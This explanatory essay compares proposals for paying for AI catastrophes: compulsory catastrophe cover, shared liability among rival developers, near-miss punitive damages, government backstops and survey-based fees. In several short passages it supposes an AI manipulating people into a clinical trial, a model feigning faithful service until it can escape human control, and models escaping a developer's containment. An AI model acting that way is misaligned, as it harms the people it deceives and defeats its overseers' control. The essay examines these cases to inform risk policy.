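Insurers now cover much of their AI risk through policies that neither mention nor exclude it, as they once covered terrorism. Several proposals try to settle in advance who would pay for an AI catastrophe. They differ most in who would lose money if somebody underestimated the risk.

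### Do insurers price the risks they recognise?

Trout draws on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism to argue that insurers price the dangers they recognise fairly well but miss the ones they never considered.

He compares how two kinds of insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers came through fairly well because they had studied past epidemics and some regulators had made them hold capital against a new one. Insurers who sold business-interruption cover, which replaces income a company loses when it has to stop operating, took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

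Terrorism fits his conclusion less well. Earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Trout finds it curious that American insurers barely reacted. Reinsurers had abandoned the London market after a Provisional IRA bombing campaign, which led to the creation of a terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993. American insurers therefore had a public warning eight years before the September 11 attacks, but they continued to cover terrorism without charging for it, even though they knew the risk existed.

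Some business-interruption insurers had also considered pandemics and believed their policies excluded them, but courts ruled otherwise. Those insurers lost money because of bad wording as well as a lack of foresight.

Trout has only four cases, so his conclusion depends heavily on how he classifies them, and he does so knowing how each turned out. If he blamed the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 on ransomware instead of the pandemic, they would be an example of insurers mispricing a danger they knew about. The nuclear and cyber insurers he counts as successes had low limits or broad exclusions and have never had to pay for the worst case. The life insurers are better evidence because they did pay for a pandemic, but they could use records of earlier epidemics, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes.

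Recognising a danger can also lead insurers to exclude it. In the 1990s, insurers expected older computers to fail in 2000, so they excluded those losses and pressed clients to repair their systems. Trout suggests that insurers rehearse AI disasters, as the federal terrorism programme requires them to do for terrorist attacks. Rehearsals could help insurers set better prices for cover they have already agreed to sell, but he accepts that they could also lead to new exclusions.

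### Trout's mandate

Trout would therefore make cover compulsory for the few developers at the frontier, and only for named catastrophes such as biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Each policy would have a limit of roughly $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude the named dangers. Developers could not use captives, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating. (Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and might gain from such a law. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.)

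He contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many ordinary harms up to about $100 million. Insurers could meet that mandate by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims arrived, while the largest developers used their captive insurers.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects supply to run out somewhere above $500 million, which roughly matches Kalinich's estimate of the largest single loss insurers could absorb. The government would have to get a new insurer set up to provide $2 billion of cover.

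Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. If they failed to set one up, the government could force existing insurers into a joint pool. Trout expects the pool to charge more, invest less in safety and have worse relations with its clients than a mutual would. He also values the developers' expertise, which their engineers could bring to the mutual by spending time working for it.

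If four equal developers own the mutual and one causes a $2 billion loss, the other three bear $1.5 billion of it, or $500 million each. That gives each developer only a modest reason to inspect its rivals, since $500 million is about 0.4% of the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet. All four would also have to follow any strict rule they imposed on one another. No single developer could control the mutual, but all four could still prefer an optimistic estimate.

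Nuclear operators have nonetheless policed one another. In a case described in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a utility ignored warnings from INPO, the industry's own inspection body. INPO then took the warnings to the company's board and to the regulator, and got the chief executive and chief operating officer removed. INPO's leverage depended partly on a government agency that could act on its warnings.

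The joint pool would have less information than a mutual, but its assessments would be more financially independent because its owners would gain nothing from releasing a model early.

Trout and colleagues also mention catastrophe bonds. Investors who buy one earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, so outsiders would bear the loss, and the bond's price would provide a rough public estimate of the danger. But most investors could not examine an AI model, so they would probably rely on a firm paid to estimate the risk, as buyers of mortgage bonds relied on the rating agencies.

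### Making rival developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. This would not require creating an insurer. Friedman models the proposal on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails.

If OpenAI caused $200 billion of harm, its competitors would owe the $70 billion or so that it could not pay. A formula would divide the bill according to how risky each competitor was, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. A developer assigned 40% of the bill would pay $28 billion, which would give it a far stronger reason to worry about a rival's safeguards than a $500 million share of a mutual's loss would.

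Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on audits and perhaps forming their own mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

A developer might take less care if it expected competitors to pay for the damage it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge competitors only once the developer has run out of money. He admits that bankruptcy could itself be harmful, for example if a reckless company bought the failed developer's technology. The law could instead charge competitors before the developer goes bankrupt and treat their payments as loans. He also argues that the public already bears this moral hazard, because victims go unpaid when a developer can't cover the damage. Charging competitors would at least move the loss to companies that can do something to reduce the risk.

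The formula is weaker than the basic idea because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size. A careful developer would therefore pay as much as a careless one of the same size. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking, but not by testing its models more thoroughly.

The rivals would also have to find out what was happening inside one another's laboratories, and Friedman's plan produces no premium or published estimate. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would probably reduce the value of the others too, just when they had to pay. As Friedman says, the plan depends on a court first finding somebody liable.

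### Damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging developers before a catastrophe, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the same fault could have caused.

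The amount added to each award depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses, courts could recover the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe by adding $10 billion to each award. With only ten, they would have to add $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are that rare, and says the government might then have to approve models before release, as it does with new drugs.

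The developer would lose money under this plan, but the judge or jury estimating the risk would lose nothing by getting it wrong. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary wildly. He also warns that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards, and that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process.

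Large penalties would also give companies a strong reason not to document near misses. Lawyers already discourage written reports on cyberattacks, where much less money is at stake. A court can impose these penalties only if someone sues. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of near miss Weil describes, but Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, so no judge could add a penalty.

### Precautions against small and large losses

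Near-miss damages work only if small accidents and catastrophes have common causes. Trout's mandate rests on a similar assumption, because a $2 billion policy can reduce a trillion-dollar risk only through precautions that help prevent both smaller accidents and catastrophes.

Small and large losses sometimes have common causes. A closed test environment that had kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face would also have made a more dangerous escape harder. Strict limits on an agent's access can prevent both a bad refund and an attack on a power grid.

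In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% chance each year of escaping its developer's control. In 99 escapes out of 100 it causes $2 billion of harm, and in the other it causes $1 trillion. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays $2 billion either way, so its expected cost is $20 million a year. Containment that halved the chance of an escape would reduce the insurer's expected cost by $10 million a year and the expected harm to the public by about $60 million a year. The insurer has a reason to demand that containment if it costs less than $10 million a year.

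A safeguard such as a reliable way to shut down every copy of the model could keep the rare escape from growing into a trillion-dollar disaster, while leaving escapes just as common. It would prevent nearly $100 million a year in expected harm but save the insurer nothing.

Trout argues that beyond some point, higher stakes stop making developers take more precautions. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, he suggested that a liability cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. Since $200 billion is a hundred times the cover in his later mandate, this argument gives no reason to think that $2 billion is enough. Doing less might also be the right response to a risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

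Some catastrophes might come without any earlier losses. Weil describes a model that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it can escape human control. Its insurer would see years without a claim and might lower the premium. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could also cause no insured damage before the first attack. If a developer's published research pushed its competitors into rushing out unsafe models, no court would trace the harm back to that developer, so its insurer would never face a claim.

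### Free and flat-priced backstops

Only a government could cover losses too large for the industry to pay. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, to cover losses beyond what private money pays, as the early Price-Anderson Act did for reactors. It cites a rough plan by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and an industry-financed fund covers losses up to the low tens of billions.

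If that fund held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay $179.5 billion of a $200 billion disaster, or about 90%, unless the law made the developer use up its own assets first. The insurers and the industry would have reasons to estimate how often a disaster might happen, but neither would lose more if it turned out ten times worse than they had assumed.

A government backstop has value to the people it protects even if private insurance proves good enough and the government never has to pay, the case in which CSIS says it would cost nothing. With a 0.1% chance each year of that $179.5 billion bill, the backstop is worth about $180 million a year to them, although the government would have a 98% chance of going twenty years without paying. If developers get it for free, they have less reason to find out whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. CSIS cites a similar complaint that TRIA works as a subsidy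 and has created moral hazard.

Charging a flat price does little to encourage safety. Trout points out that the government once set the fee for its indemnity of nuclear operators by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller reactor, but not by running the plant more safely. Michigan's flat-fee fund for tank leaks had the same weakness.

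The government would still be exposed even if it refused to create a backstop. It can't convincingly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse, so developers may already benefit from a free, unspoken guarantee. If the guarantee were explicit, the government could at least charge them for it.

The law would also have to define exactly which events trigger payment. CSIS cites Merck as a warning, because its insurers argued that the NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war. Merck and its insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. CSIS wants a national record of AI incidents before Congress sets the terms, so that Congress is not working "in the dark". Such a record would help with common failures, but it would contain few or none of the disasters the backstop is for.

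### Fees from a survey of experts

In a paper on uninsurable risks, written before he joined AIUC, Trout proposes a government guarantee with a price meant to follow the risk. Every developer that trained a model above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the damages from a disaster.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. To estimate the probability, it would survey experts, including the developers, every year, asking, for example, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a given disaster. If the answer for a $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

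Some of the money would go back into safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more when a project had several backers. Under the usual formula, called quadratic financing, the government would add $12 million to four contributions of $1 million each, but nothing to a single contribution of $4 million. Developers could cheat by trading contributions to one another's projects, so this part also needs rules against collusion.

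The survey has to reward good answers although nobody can check them against a disaster that may never happen. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it proves more common than the experts predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

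where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

This works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose 100 experts must say whether a risk is high or low, and they start out thinking each equally likely. If it is high, 60% of them will have seen worrying evidence, and if it is low, 20% will. An expert who has seen such evidence now thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is high, and so predicts that half of the group will answer "high". An expert who hasn't seen any puts that chance at a third and predicts that a third will. If everybody answers honestly, the scores are:

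| | Risk is high | Risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering "high" | 60% | 20% |
| Average prediction for "high" | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Score for "high" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Share answering "low" | 40% | 80% |
| Average prediction for "low" | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Score for "low" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth. The worried expert expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, for answering "high" and −0.19 for answering "low". The unworried expert expects +0.05 for "low" and −0.28 for "high".

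That holds only while each expert expects a large enough majority of the others to be honest and has no other reason to lie. If all 100 agreed to answer "low" and to predict that 5% would answer "high", the payments would penalize a lone expert who honestly answered "high". That answer would have a 1% share and score ln(1 ÷ 5), or −1.61, compared with about +0.04 for "low". Trout proposes fining colluders, rewarding whistleblowers and stopping participants from running their own surveys just beforehand. But frontier AI has a small circle of experts, and some work for developers or hope to. Others might exaggerate the danger because they want development to slow down.

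Developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate reduces their fees. In the example above, if one false answer saved a developer $1 million, each point of the score would have to be worth more than about $3.3 million for honesty to be more profitable. Trout's alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answers. A developer would then gain nothing by lying on its own, and an honest answer could raise its rivals' fees.

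But this also discards the answers of the people who know most about that developer's safeguards. Outside experts might have to judge the developer mainly by the computing power it uses. If the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one for a run of the same size, which is the fault Trout finds in the old nuclear fees.

One advantage of the fee over insurance and lawsuits is that developers would pay it before training, so it could discourage a risky run even if a disaster would leave nobody able to pay or collect damages. Trout says early studies of the Bayesian Truth Serum agree with the theory but that it needs more tests.

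Honest experts can all make the same mistake, as the Rasmussen team may have done about reactors. If the true chance of the $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 1,000, the developer should have paid $1 billion for its training run instead of $100 million. Taxpayers would bear the other $900 million of expected harm. The experts would still keep their bonuses, because the method compares their answers only with one another's.
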